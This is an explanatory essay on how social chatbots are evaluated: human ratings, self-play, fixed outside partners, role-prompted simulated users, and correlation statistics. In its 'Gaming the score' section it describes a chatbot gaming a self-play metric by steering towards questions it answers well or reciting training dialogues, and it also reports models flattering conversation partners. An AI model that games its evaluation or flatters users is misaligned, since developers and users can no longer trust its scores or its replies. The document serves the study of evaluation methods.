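# Evaluating chatbots with a language model that plays a social role

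## How conversations with chatbots are evaluated

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. If its purpose is to book a ticket or correct a bill, a tester can check whether it did so. Social chatbots, which offer company, comfort or small talk, have no such outcome to check, so they are judged by how the conversation went for the person. Researchers have therefore relied on human judgement, which is slow and expensive and must be repeated for every new chatbot. In *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2023) proposed a substitute called DEP (Dialog system Evaluation framework based on Prompting). A large language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, plays the role of the person and converses with the chatbot being tested. The same model then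 scores the conversations.

The *evaluated chatbot* is the system being tested. The *simulated partner* is a language model that plays a person, following a *role prompt* that describes the person's identity, situation and goals. Whether a simulated partner can replace a real person depends on what human evaluation measures and how well it does so.

### What a single reply hides

In the cheapest human test, a researcher takes a few lines of existing dialogue, often from the chatbot's training dataset, has the chatbot produce the next line, and asks a judge to assess that one reply. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) calls this static evaluation and gives an example of what it misses. One chatbot answered the line "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which is sensible enough. In a live chat, a user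 told the same chatbot about feeling sad, and it answered "no". When the user insisted, it apologised twice in the same reply and added that it did not want to know. When the user called it weird, it answered "i'm sorry", the same reply that had looked fine in the static test.

A single reply cannot show whether a chatbot repeats itself, contradicts itself or loses the thread, because these faults involve how replies relate to each other. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) observed differences between chatbots emerging over a conversation. Crowd workers chose between two chatbots' replies at every step, and their choices tended to be closer to an even split in the first one or two replies than later on. Openings consist largely of greetings, which offer little to judge.

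A fixed context also has the defect that the chatbot being tested didn't write it. In a real conversation, a chatbot's own earlier replies are part of the text it responds to. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of those replies on tasks such as coding and arithmetic. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by a small amount, 0.027 on average on a normalised scale. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the outcome in 63.7% of these, but most replacements changed nothing, so a model's earlier replies can do damage, but only particular replies do.

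Models can perform much worse when a task is spread over a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or piece by piece, and average performance fell from 90% to 65%. Li and colleagues tested five models, including newer ones, and found that how well a model did with all the instructions at once did not predict whether it would still do well when they came piece by piece.

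The evidence on social conduct is more mixed. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 26 models for faults such as flattery or posing as a replacement for human company. It used 969 opening messages and 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had no violations but a later one did. Models committed more violations in the conversations, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, with Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra doing best on both sets. Huang and colleagues selected both sets for their tendency to provoke violations, so the difference can't be used as an estimate for everyday chat. The results do suggest that opening replies can rank models fairly well while understating how often they misbehave.

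### Two jobs, and who can do them

Testing a chatbot on whole conversations requires a person or program to talk with it and a person or program to score the result. Researchers have used many combinations of people and programs in these two roles.

| Test | Who converses with the evaluated chatbot | Who scores |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, live chats rated one chatbot at a time | A crowd worker | The same crowd worker |
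| Smith and colleagues, self-chats | A copy of the chatbot | Crowd workers who read the logs |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, self-play | A copy of the chatbot | A formula fitted to human ratings |
| Laban and colleagues | A language model that reveals a task piece by piece | A program that checks the answer |
| Huang and colleagues, conversations | Real users, through their recorded messages | A language model |
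| Svikhnushina and Pu | A language model that plays a social role | The same language model |

The partner can also be a different chatbot. Deriu and colleagues (2020), cited by Smith and colleagues, had pairs of chatbots converse and asked people to judge the logs. In *self-play*, a chatbot converses with a copy of itself. A *judge model* is a language model that reads a finished conversation and scores it.

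Distinguishing the conversation partner's job from the judge's is useful because either can fail on its own. An evaluation is of little use if the partner steers the chatbot into conversations that no person would have, or if the judge rewards the wrong things.

When people rate a chatbot, it matters whether they took part in the conversation. A *first-party rating* comes from the person who had the conversation, and a *third-party rating* comes from someone who only read it. Svikhnushina and Pu call these "online" and "offline", without referring to the internet, and compare the third-party rater to a critic who judges a restaurant from other diners' reviews. Smith and colleagues point out that third-party rating lets researchers reuse old logs and compare a new chatbot with earlier ones without collecting all the data again. But they suspect that people find it harder to rate a conversation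 they were not in, and the two kinds of rating may not agree.

### Turns and exchanges

A *turn* is one message by one side, and an *exchange* is two turns, one from each side. Papers count turns differently, which can double or halve the apparent length of a conversation. Smith and colleagues stop after six turns each, or twelve messages in total. Li and colleagues count a user's message and the model's reply together as one turn. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built on patients' medical questions, counts from zero, so its "turn 1" is the second exchange. The drop in GPT-5's score from 75.2 at turn 0 to 59.0 at turn 1 therefore came immediately after the first answer.

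### A human study in detail: iEval

In *iEval*, Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu (2022) ran the human study that DEP was later designed to imitate. They took their situations from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 conversations in which one crowd worker described an occasion when they felt an emotion such as joy or terror, and another responded. From the 2,547 conversations in its test set, they kept the 527 that had a description of medium length and a clearly emotional opening line. They proofread these and selected 480 that covered a variety of topics, half of them positive and half negative.

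The evaluation covered four chatbots, all far smaller than current models. Blender had about 90 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), MEED and Plain had about 40 million each, and MIME had about 18 million.

The researchers recruited workers for 240 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. In each task, a worker played two characters, one in a happy situation and one in an unhappy one, and talked to all four chatbots as each character. This produced eight conversations per task, or 1,920 in total. The worker read an emotion and a situation, imagined being in it, and began with an opening line supplied by the researchers. Each conversation lasted six turns, or three exchanges, and ended with the chatbot's third reply. The 2023 paper also counts six turns, but the 2022 paper counts three. Workers saw colour codes instead of the chatbots' names,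 and the order of chatbots and moods varied from worker to worker.

After each conversation, the worker rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and whether its replies made sense. After talking to all four chatbots, the worker sorted them into Bad, Okay and Good, with ties allowed. Svikhnushina and Pu later use this sorting as an overall three-point rating of each dialogue. That is reasonable, but the worker could compare all four chatbots, whereas a judge model that scores one log at a time cannot.

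Blender ranked highest and MIME lowest. MIME answered the first message passably but then became incoherent. In its third reply to a frightened woman alone in her house, it told her "i am sure that you are a good feeling". MEED and Plain ranked between them, with workers preferring MEED in happy situations and Plain in unhappy ones. MEED asks a lot of questions. When a person was frightened by gunfire in the neighbourhood, it asked what kind of guns, then asked much the same thing in its next reply. In a statistical model of the overall ratings, making sense had by far the largest coefficient, at 1.01, compared with 0.35 for empathy and −0.32 for repetitiveness. The study of empathy therefore largely measured whether the chatbots could write coherent replies. The researchers acknowledge that larger models ranked higher, but they cite the reversal between MEED and Plain, which are the same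 size, as evidence that the test measures more than fluency.

These workers were acting out situations they were not in. Svikhnushina and colleagues defend role-play as a common procedure in the social sciences, but they argue for first-party rating on the grounds that only the person who feels an emotion can reveal its full complexity. By that standard, a worker who only imagines fear cannot fully reveal it either. The workers did experience the chatbot's behaviour at first hand, including the tedium of being asked the same question twice. Smith and colleagues' workers also played characters, based on two-sentence descriptions. A simulated partner that reproduces the iEval scores therefore matches the ratings of people who were paid to play a part, which does not establish whether it would match those of people in real distress.

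The tasks took 20.6 minutes on average and paid $2.50 each, so 240 tasks came to about 82 hours of work and $600, before platform fees and the researchers' own time. Smith and colleagues report that comparing one pair of chatbots on one question took about six hours of labour. These amounts are modest for a single study, but adding a new chatbot means paying to rate the old ones again, because Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single chatbots shifted so much with the day of collection that they had to run all their chatbots at once.

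### Two levels of agreement

Researchers validate an automatic method by comparing its scores with human scores, usually through a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Here *x* is the automatic score of a conversation and *z* is its human score. *Dialogue-level correlation* compares *x* with *z* conversation by conversation. *System-level correlation* first averages *x* and *z* over each chatbot's conversations, then compares the averages. In this invented example, four chatbots have three conversations each, scored out of ten, and the *x* and *z* scores are listed in the same order.

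| Chatbot | Human scores | Human average | Automatic scores | Automatic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 | 4 | 5, 2, 5 | 4 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 4, 7, 4 | 5 |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | 6 | 7, 4, 7 | 6 |
| D | 4, 7, 10 | 7 | 6, 9, 6 | 7 |

The averages agree perfectly because the errors cancel out, so the system-level correlation is 1. Across the twelve single conversations, the correlation is only 0.26. Within any one chatbot it is zero, so the automatic score is useless for finding the conversations that went wrong. Real data can show a similar pattern. On DSTC9, a set of 2,200 conversations with 11 chatbots and third-party ratings, Svikhnushina and Pu's judge model reached a correlation of 0.980 at system level and 0.274 at dialogue level. Such a judge can help a developer choose between chatbots, but it is not reliable enough to flag individual bad conversations.

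Even at the "dialogue level", scores can be grouped in more than one way, as the 0.26 and the zero show. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compare four ways of grouping scores and find that the choice changes which automatic methods look best. System-level grouping was the weakest of the four at telling two methods apart.

The choice of correlation coefficient also matters. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while *Spearman correlation*, a rank correlation, compares only their order. For example, if people give four chatbots average scores of 2.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2, and an automatic method gives them 2.0, 7.2, 7.1 and 7.0, Pearson correlation is above 0.99 because both sets of scores put the first chatbot far below the rest. Spearman correlation is only 0.2 because the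 order of the other three is reversed. If those three are really indistinguishable, the reversal is meaningless and Spearman correlation makes the method look worse than it is. But if a developer needs to decide which of the three to release, the high Pearson correlation is misleading.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that YiSi-2, an automatic measure of machine translation quality, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human scores over 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 without two outlying systems. They also found that correlations over only four systems are unstable. In one case, the correlation went from 1 to −1 when the set of four moved up one place in the ranking.

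Svikhnushina and Pu chose Pearson correlation because it preserves the size of the gap between the best and worst chatbots, which a rank correlation discards. In iEval, Blender is well ahead of the other chatbots and MIME is far behind, so a method that scores those two accurately will have a high Pearson correlation almost regardless of how it scores MEED and Plain.

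## Why a chatbot talking to itself can mislead

In self-play, a chatbot talks to a copy of itself, so its score depends partly on how it behaves as the partner, a role it will never play for a real user. The copy also resembles few of the people who will talk to the chatbot. Self-play is still the easiest way to give a chatbot a conversation partner, because it needs no crowd workers, second model or role prompt. The version that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2019 appeared to predict human ratings better than any earlier automatic measure.

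### How self-play becomes a score

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared twelve chatbots. They trained three neural network designs separately on film scripts and on casual conversations from Reddit, and made each chatbot in a plain version and a version with extra training on emotion and meaning. People chatted with the chatbots and gave 565 ratings on seven-point scales, with 36 to 56 ratings for each chatbot.

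In the self-play conversations, a program fed each reply back to the chatbot as its next input. Each chatbot produced 100 ten-turn conversations. In one sample, a chatbot trained on Reddit asks "how do you deal with people?" and follows this with "i've been on reddit for a long time".

The researchers scored these conversations with a hybrid measure, M_H, which is a weighted sum:

M_H = λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂ + … + λₙMₙ + M₀

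Each M is a measurement a program makes of a conversation, each λ is its weight, and M₀ is a constant. Some measurements concern sentiment. A classifier trained on Twitter messages predicts which of 64 emojis would suit a message, and the researchers use these predictions to estimate how positive the message is, how the user's mood shifts after a reply and whether the two sides' moods match. They also count each "ha" as laughter. Other measurements compare the meaning of one message with the next, and the rest count words and questions as signs of engagement.

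The researchers used linear regression to find the weights (the λs) that best reproduce people's ratings of their own conversations. To score one chatbot, they set aside every human conversation with it, fitted the weights on conversations with the other eleven chatbots, and applied those weights to its 100 self-play conversations. The chatbot's score is the average over those 100 conversations.

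The weights come from conversations with people, but the researchers apply them to self-play, where the chatbot talks to itself, and this changes what some of the measurements mean. A long message from a person suggests interest, but in self-play it shows only that the chatbot writes long messages. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that constant questions, or messages that closely resemble each other, can accompany less varied replies in self-play, although both are useful signs in conversations with people.

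### What the correlation shows

Across the twelve chatbots, M_H from self-play had a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with human ratings of quality and above 0.8 with human ratings of empathy. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report correlations below 0.5 for earlier automatic measures.

With only twelve chatbots, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. People also preferred the six chatbots trained on Reddit (average quality 2.68) to the six trained on film scripts (2.26). Calculating the correlation between the published quality ratings and a label that records only the training data gives 0.83. A score could therefore correlate with quality above 0.7 just by reflecting the style of the Reddit chatbots. Holding out one chatbot at a time does not prevent this, because the fit still includes five others with the same training data.

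The comparison with earlier measures is also less reliable than it looks. One of them, embedding average, compares the words of a chatbot's reply with those of the original reply in the dataset. Its correlation with quality is 0.87 when calculated from the published figures for the twelve chatbots. The reported correlations below 0.5 probably come from individual ratings, which are much noisier than the averages used for the self-play result.

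The experiment shows that self-play can separate groups of chatbots that people also tell apart. But people rated the quality of all twelve chatbots between 2.0 and 2.9 out of seven, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether self-play can tell a good chatbot from a slightly better one.

### Gaming the score

In a published review of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, one reviewer objected that a chatbot in self-play could ask only the questions it answers well. In the extreme case, it could ignore the opening line and recite a conversation between two people from its training data, turn by turn. Developers may produce such a chatbot by accident if they keep choosing the version with the highest score or use the score as a training signal.

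Ghandeharioun and colleagues checked whether their chatbots were reciting training data in self-play and found that the conversations differed from it. They also accept that self-play can mislead. Their score is meant for judging a finished chatbot, and they advise anyone who trains a chatbot to raise the score to calculate it from conversations with an outside model or a fixed copy of the chatbot. A fixed copy at least doesn't change along with the chatbot during training, though it starts with all the same blind spots.

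*Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems* (Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) checked a self-play result with people. The chatbot it studied asks for donations to a charity. Before each reply, one version drafts two candidates, simulates two short continuations of each, and sends the candidate whose continuations score best. In an earlier self-play test, where the same model played both the fundraiser and the potential donor, this version produced more positive conversations and a stronger apparent intention to donate than a version without look-ahead. But the look-ahead selected replies that worked on the model's imitation of a donor, and the test used that same imitation.

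Thirty students talked to one version or the other, and the analysis used 28 of their questionnaires. They agreed that the look-ahead version was friendlier, but they were less willing to use it again, and neither question about donating showed a significant difference. The study is small, and with 19 questions tested at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance. The students' reluctance could also be explained by the five to ten seconds that look-ahead added to every reply, which they noticed. Self-play cannot detect this effect because waiting does not affect a copy of the chatbot.

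Sanders and colleagues suspect that pushiness also played a part, and point to a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues with negotiating chatbots. Chatbots with look-ahead or goal-directed training bargained harder, and people walked away from them without a deal more often. But when they negotiated with a basic chatbot, they reached agreement more often than two basic chatbots did with each other. A developer who had looked only at the conversations between chatbots would have wrongly concluded that these methods made agreement with people more likely.

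### Partners from outside

An obvious remedy is to have different chatbots talk to one another. *ChatMatch* (Yang et al., 2022) does this in a tournament where each chatbot talks to the others. *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Kishinami et al., 2022) compares such a tournament with self-play and with its own design, in which every evaluated chatbot talks to the same fixed set of outside chatbots.

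The study evaluated eleven chatbots and used 24 others as the fixed partners. Each conversation began with two lines from EmpatheticDialogues and continued for five exchanges. The same automatic scorer rated every conversation by estimating how likely a large dialogue model would be to follow each of the chatbot's messages with a negative reaction, so any difference between the three designs comes from the conversations. For the human ranking, people held 50 conversations with each of the eleven chatbots, and five crowd workers rated each conversation from its log.

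| Partner | Pairs | Conversations | Rank correlation, overall | Specific replies | Sensible replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the chatbot | 11 | 11,000 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| The other evaluated chatbots | 110 | 66,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 24 fixed outside chatbots | 264 | 158,400 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Outside partners did better on all three questions, but by modest amounts. With eleven chatbots, correcting the rank of just one that was four places out of position would raise the correlation by about as much as the step from 0.77 to 0.85. Sato and colleagues also chose the final form of their scorer after seeing how well its variants agreed with these same human ratings, so all the correlations are probably a little high. The comparison between partners should still hold, because every design had the same advantage.

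Two conversations suggest why outside partners help. In both, a small chatbot introduces itself as a sales manager. A capable partner asks about its hobbies, and they have a coherent conversation about chess. A weaker partner keeps asking where the company is, and the chatbot changes its job from sales to marketing and places its small Midwestern company in Los Angeles. Real users are often unclear or repetitive, so evaluators need to know how a chatbot copes with such messages, but in self-play it receives only the kind of message it writes itself.

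Whoever picks the entrants in a tournament can influence the result, a problem that fixed partners avoid. Chatbots tend to repeat themselves when they talk to closely related chatbots, and the scorer marks repetition down. Sato and colleagues used this to rig some tournaments. They entered a chatbot they wanted to put at a disadvantage, two related chatbots that differed from it mainly in size, and a fourth chatbot they wanted to help. The targeted chatbot then had most of its conversations with the two related ones.

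They tried this with two victims, each against ten possible beneficiaries. When the victim was a version of DialoGPT, four of the ten had ranked below it in the fair tournament, and two of those four moved above it. When the victim was the three-billion-parameter version of Blender, nine had ranked below it, and two of those nine moved above it. No result flipped the other way. The trick does not always work, but a developer needs it to work only once. The only sign of it in a published table would be an odd choice of competitors.

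A fixed set of partners removes that choice. It also lets a company compare a private chatbot with published results by running the shared partners itself, without releasing anything. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their set may have its own vulnerabilities. A developer who knows the 24 partners could train a chatbot against them.

### When the two sides have different jobs

The chatbots and their partners in that experiment all made small talk. In many social conversations, the two people have different roles, such as teacher and learner, or someone who is upset and someone who listens. Svikhnushina and Pu argue that self-play suits such conversations badly because developers usually build a chatbot for one of the two roles. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had raised a similar worry in 2019, asking whether self-play gives both sides the same persona and how it could represent the very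 different personas of real users.

As evidence that the roles differ, Svikhnushina and Pu cite *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (Welivita and Pu, 2020). Welivita and Pu took 20 conversations from EmpatheticDialogues for each of eight basic emotions and had an expert label each of the listeners' 521 sentences by its intent. They arrived at 15 intents.

| What the listener's sentence does | Share of 521 sentences |
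|---|---|
| Asks a question | 24.4% |
| Acknowledges what the speaker said | 22.5% |
| Agrees | 9.6% |
| Consoles | 7.9% |
| Encourages | 5.4% |
| Sympathises | 5.4% |
| Offers good wishes | 4.4% |
| Makes a suggestion | 4.0% |
| Shares an opinion | 4.0% |
| Shares an experience | 3.8% |
| Other (five intents) | 8.6% |

Nearly half of the listeners' sentences ask about the speaker's news or acknowledge it, and fewer than 8% offer an opinion or experience of the listener's own. Listeners also write less, averaging 13.7 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, compared with 17.9 for speakers.

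Welivita and Pu then trained a classifier to label each message in the roughly 25,000 conversations with one of 32 emotions, one of the eight most common intents, or a neutral category. It labelled most of the speakers' messages with an emotion and most of the listeners' messages with an intent. That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier was right only 65.9% of the time on its test set. More importantly, it had learned the emotions from descriptions of the speakers' situations and the intents from listeners' messages, so it could partly tell the two sides apart by writing style. The hand-labelled sentences do not have this problem, and they are enough to show that a listener mostly reacts to what someone else says.

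When a chatbot built for listening talks to itself, there is no user to describe a problem. In self-play, MEED, the question-prone chatbot from the iEval study, would receive its own questions. It might reply with another question, leaving neither side with a problem to respond to. Or it might make up a frightening event, and the test would then depend on how well MEED plays a victim, which it wasn't built to do. Evaluators would not learn from either conversation how MEED treats a frightened person.

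The argument against self-play is strongest for chatbots with one narrow role. Training data from ordinary conversations at least includes examples of how each side talks, and a large general model can play either side when prompted. In their 2023 paper, Svikhnushina and Pu prompt a separate model to play the speaker because the roles are unequal, but they run no self-play baseline, so their high correlations cannot show how much the separate speaker contributed. A simple, direct test would be to let the four iEval chatbots talk to themselves in the same 480 situations, score the conversations with the same judge model, and measure how far agreement with human ratings falls.

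### What current models talk about in self-play

Companies now train most chatbots as general assistants. When such a model talks to itself without further instructions, both sides are ready to help but neither has a request. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that the company gave open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

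In 90–100% of the conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, strings of emojis or near-silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations drift towards from many different starting points. In *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview with Anthropic researchers, one researcher recalls spending a "surreal night" reading the transcripts and finding much the same progression in every conversation.

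That sameness is a problem for evaluation because two hundred conversations that all take one path contain far less information than two hundred varied ones, and few users will ever take that path. To learn how Claude responds to abusive users or requests for legal advice, Anthropic had another model play 850 different users. Giving the model a task or role made the drift rarer, but in automated safety tests of this kind, Claude Opus 4 still reached the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

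Newer models' conversations with themselves end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web summary of results from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations for each of seven Claude models.

| Model | Most common topic | Common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (about 50%) | Single emojis (about 65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether its words are a performance (about 46%) | Single emojis (57%) |
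| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (about 50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

In the summary, 32% of conversations with the older Claude Opus 4.1 have a bliss ending, and none do from version 4.5 onwards. Yet *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models from other companies (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) all reach the "spiritual bliss" state in the first half of their self-conversations and remain in it. The results may differ because that study counts "symbolic compression" as part of the state, and this could include the emoji exchanges that the Anthropic figures list separately. By either definition, the conversations end in a way that a user would not recognise as a chat with an assistant.

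Open-ended prompts may encourage this, so it helps to look at conversations with a set topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial questions for 20 turns, with copies of themselves and with each other. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, and tracked how these lists changed. When debating copies of themselves, the models started close together and moved apart, each towards its own region. The same general pattern appeared when they replaced the "supporter" and "opposer" roles with a neutral "discussant", and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

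Their numerical test of separation is less convincing. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages, and treat a value above one as a sign of separate regions. But the distance between two groups already includes the spread within each, so the ratio cannot fall below one. The scores for conversational style are easier to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model gave Nemotron 0.84 for agreement in self-play and Grok 4.1 0.12. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next highest model scored 0.12.

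These differences undermine comparisons between chatbots. In self-play, Nemotron faces a partner that agrees with nearly everything, while Grok faces one that rarely agrees, so the two models are tested under different conditions. If Nemotron then looks more pleasant, it may be the more pleasant chatbot, or its partner may have given it no reason to be unpleasant.

An outside partner gives every chatbot the same opponent, but it also influences how the chatbot behaves. Ko and Geiping measured the distance between two models' final messages when the models debated each other and when each debated itself. Averaged over 17 pairs, the distance was 23.6% smaller when the models debated each other. Some of this is expected because two sides of one debate respond to the same points. But habits also spread between models. Models flattered more when they debated Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen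 3.5 than when they debated themselves, and they commented more on the conversation when they debated Claude Haiku. Anyone who tests a chatbot for flattery therefore needs to know how much the partner contributes to it.

### Where self-play is still useful

Self-play works well as a quick check after a developer changes a chatbot. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same opening lines and look for repeated phrases, empty replies or sudden changes of subject. This needs no data beyond a few openings, which is why another of the NeurIPS reviewers thought it useful for systems still in development. Because chatbots tend to repeat themselves when they talk to copies, self-play may exaggerate this fault and make it easier to spot. If the new version does worse, the developer can pair it with the old one to find out whether its replies have deteriorated or it has only become a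 worse partner. Finding no faults is less informative, since self-play never exposes the chatbot to a confused or angry user.

Conversations between equals are another reasonable use of self-play. In small talk, both sides ask, answer and change the subject, so a copy of the chatbot can do roughly what a person would. *BotChat* (2023) tests this kind of conversation by having language models continue dialogues from opening lines written by people, then giving the results to a judge model. The rank correlation of 0.77 that Sato and colleagues found for self-play also comes from small talk. A developer who needs only a rough ordering of chatbots may find that good enough for the price.

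Self-play is also the natural test when copies of a model will talk to each other in use, as they do when developers assign several agents to one project. The drift towards gratitude or endless discussion of how to stop is a fault that could then disrupt real work, so the developer needs to see it.

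## Prompting a model to play the other person

DEP supplies what self-play lacks, a partner with a problem to talk about, by means of a role prompt only a few sentences long.

### One conversation, step by step

Svikhnushina and Pu used text-davinci-003, the most capable of OpenAI's InstructGPT models in early 2023. Current chat models keep the user's messages and the assistant's separate, but this one took a text and continued it. DEP therefore writes the conversation as an unfinished script and has the model add the speaker's next line.

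1. A program fills the gaps in the role prompt with an emotion and a situation from the iEval study.
2. It adds the label "Speaker" and the opening line that goes with that situation in the iEval data.
3. It passes the messages so far, without the role prompt, to the evaluated chatbot, which writes a reply.
4. It adds the reply to the script under the label "Listener" and ends the script with an empty "Speaker" label.
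5. It sends the whole script, role prompt included, to the model, which writes the speaker's next line.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the chatbot has replied three times.

Because the opening line comes from the human data, the model writes only two of the six messages. It never responds to the chatbot's third reply, so a mistake in that reply has no consequences within the conversation.

The role prompt consists of three sentences in the first person.

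| Part | Wording | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "I am a Speaker" | Makes the model the one with a story to tell |
| Emotion | "feeling", then a label such as *terrified* | Sets the mood |
| Situation | "because", then a short description | Provides something to talk about |
| Expectation | "expecting empathy and understanding" | States what the speaker wants from the listener |
| Instruction | "I respond as a Speaker" | Keeps the model on its own side of the conversation |

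The iEval workers started from much the same material. The prompt doesn't specify the speaker's age, temperament or way of writing, or which facts to hold back. For other social situations, Svikhnushina and Pu offer a looser template with blanks for the situation and the thoughts the speaker is sharing. They expect vaguer prompts to need longer conversations.

### What each side can see

In an invented example, the emotion is *anxious* and the situation is that the speaker's landlord is selling the building. The opening line is "I got a letter from my landlord last week." The chatbot being evaluated might ask whether the rent is going up. The model, which has the situation in its prompt, answers, "No, he's selling the whole building. I've hardly slept since." The chatbot replies that this sounds hard and asks how long the speaker has lived there. "Nine years," the model writes, "and my mum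 has the flat downstairs." The chatbot says it must be worrying for both of them, and the conversation ends.

The chatbot never received the word "anxious" or the description of the situation. It learned about the sale by asking about the letter. The model made up the nine years and the mother, which appear in neither the prompt nor the opening line, and nothing in DEP's prompt prevents this. Another chatbot tested on the same situation might talk to a speaker who moved in last spring and has no family nearby, so the two tests would not be quite the same.

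Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, a paper on training assistants to anticipate their users' replies, have a compact notation for this division of information. Let *h* be the conversation up to the user's latest message, *a* the chatbot's reply, *u* the user's next message, and *z* whatever the user knows and the chatbot does not. Then

a ~ π(· | h)  and  u ~ U(· | h, a, z)

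The chatbot draws its reply from a distribution π that depends only on the conversation. The user's next message comes from a distribution U that also depends on the chatbot's reply and on *z*. In DEP, *z* is the role prompt. If the chatbot's input included *z*, the chatbot could console a frightened user before the user mentioned anything frightening, and the test would no longer measure how well it responds to what the user says.

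Some iEval openings reveal most of *z*. In one, the speaker says they missed the pass mark in a maths test by one percent and are devastated. This gives both the situation and the emotion, so the chatbot has little left to discover.

### How the chatbots responded to the model

Svikhnushina and Pu reran every iEval situation with the same four chatbots, producing 1,920 new conversations to compare with the human ones. They labelled the emotion or intent of every message with Welivita and Pu's error-prone classifier, which probably makes similar mistakes in both sets. The table shows the eight main labels for the chatbots' replies, as percentages of all replies at that turn.

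| Label | Turn 2, to people | Turn 2, to the model | Turn 4, to people | Turn 4, to the model | Turn 6, to people | Turn 6, to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 53.0 | 52.9 | 34.8 | 23.9 | 27.7 | 14.3 |
| Acknowledging | 13.8 | 13.9 | 20.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 32.8 |
| Sympathising | 18.7 | 18.5 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| Encouraging | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Wishing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
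| Agreeing | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Consoling | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Neutral | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The percentages are a safer guide than the published counts, which add up to about twice the number of conversations at each turn.

Half the sum of the label-by-label differences between two columns is roughly the share of replies that would need a different label for the columns to match. The sum is halved because a reply that moves from one label to another changes two percentages. Across the labels that appear in both published top-ten lists, the result is about 1 percentage point at turn 2, 14 points at turn 4 and 17 points at turn 6. These figures slightly understate the gap between the columns because they omit the other labels. At turn 4, the ten most frequent labels cover 98.2% of the replies to the model but only 94.4% of the replies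 to people, so people also drew more of the unusual replies.

The two sets match almost perfectly at turn 2 because the chatbots were answering the same opening lines in both, and text-davinci-003 had not yet written anything. Any remaining differences presumably come from randomness in the chatbots. The role-playing model is first tested at turn 4, where the chatbots are answering a line it wrote. Svikhnushina and Pu compared the distributions with chi-square and permutation tests and found them statistically identical only at turn 2. The drop in questioning at turn 4 is more than seven times its standard error, even counting only 1,920 replies in each set, which is far too large to be chance.

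They nevertheless consider the new conversations a reasonable approximation of the human ones, with some justification. Questioning, acknowledging, sympathising and encouraging are the four most common labels in every column, and at turn 4 at most one reply in six would need a new label for the two sets of percentages to match. That may be close enough for a rough ranking of four very unequal chatbots. But the new conversations are a poor basis for judging how many questions a chatbot asks, because by turn 6 the chatbots asked the model about half as many questions as they had asked people. The published percentages pool all four chatbots, so they cannot show whether the new conversations favoured MEED, which tends to ask many questions.

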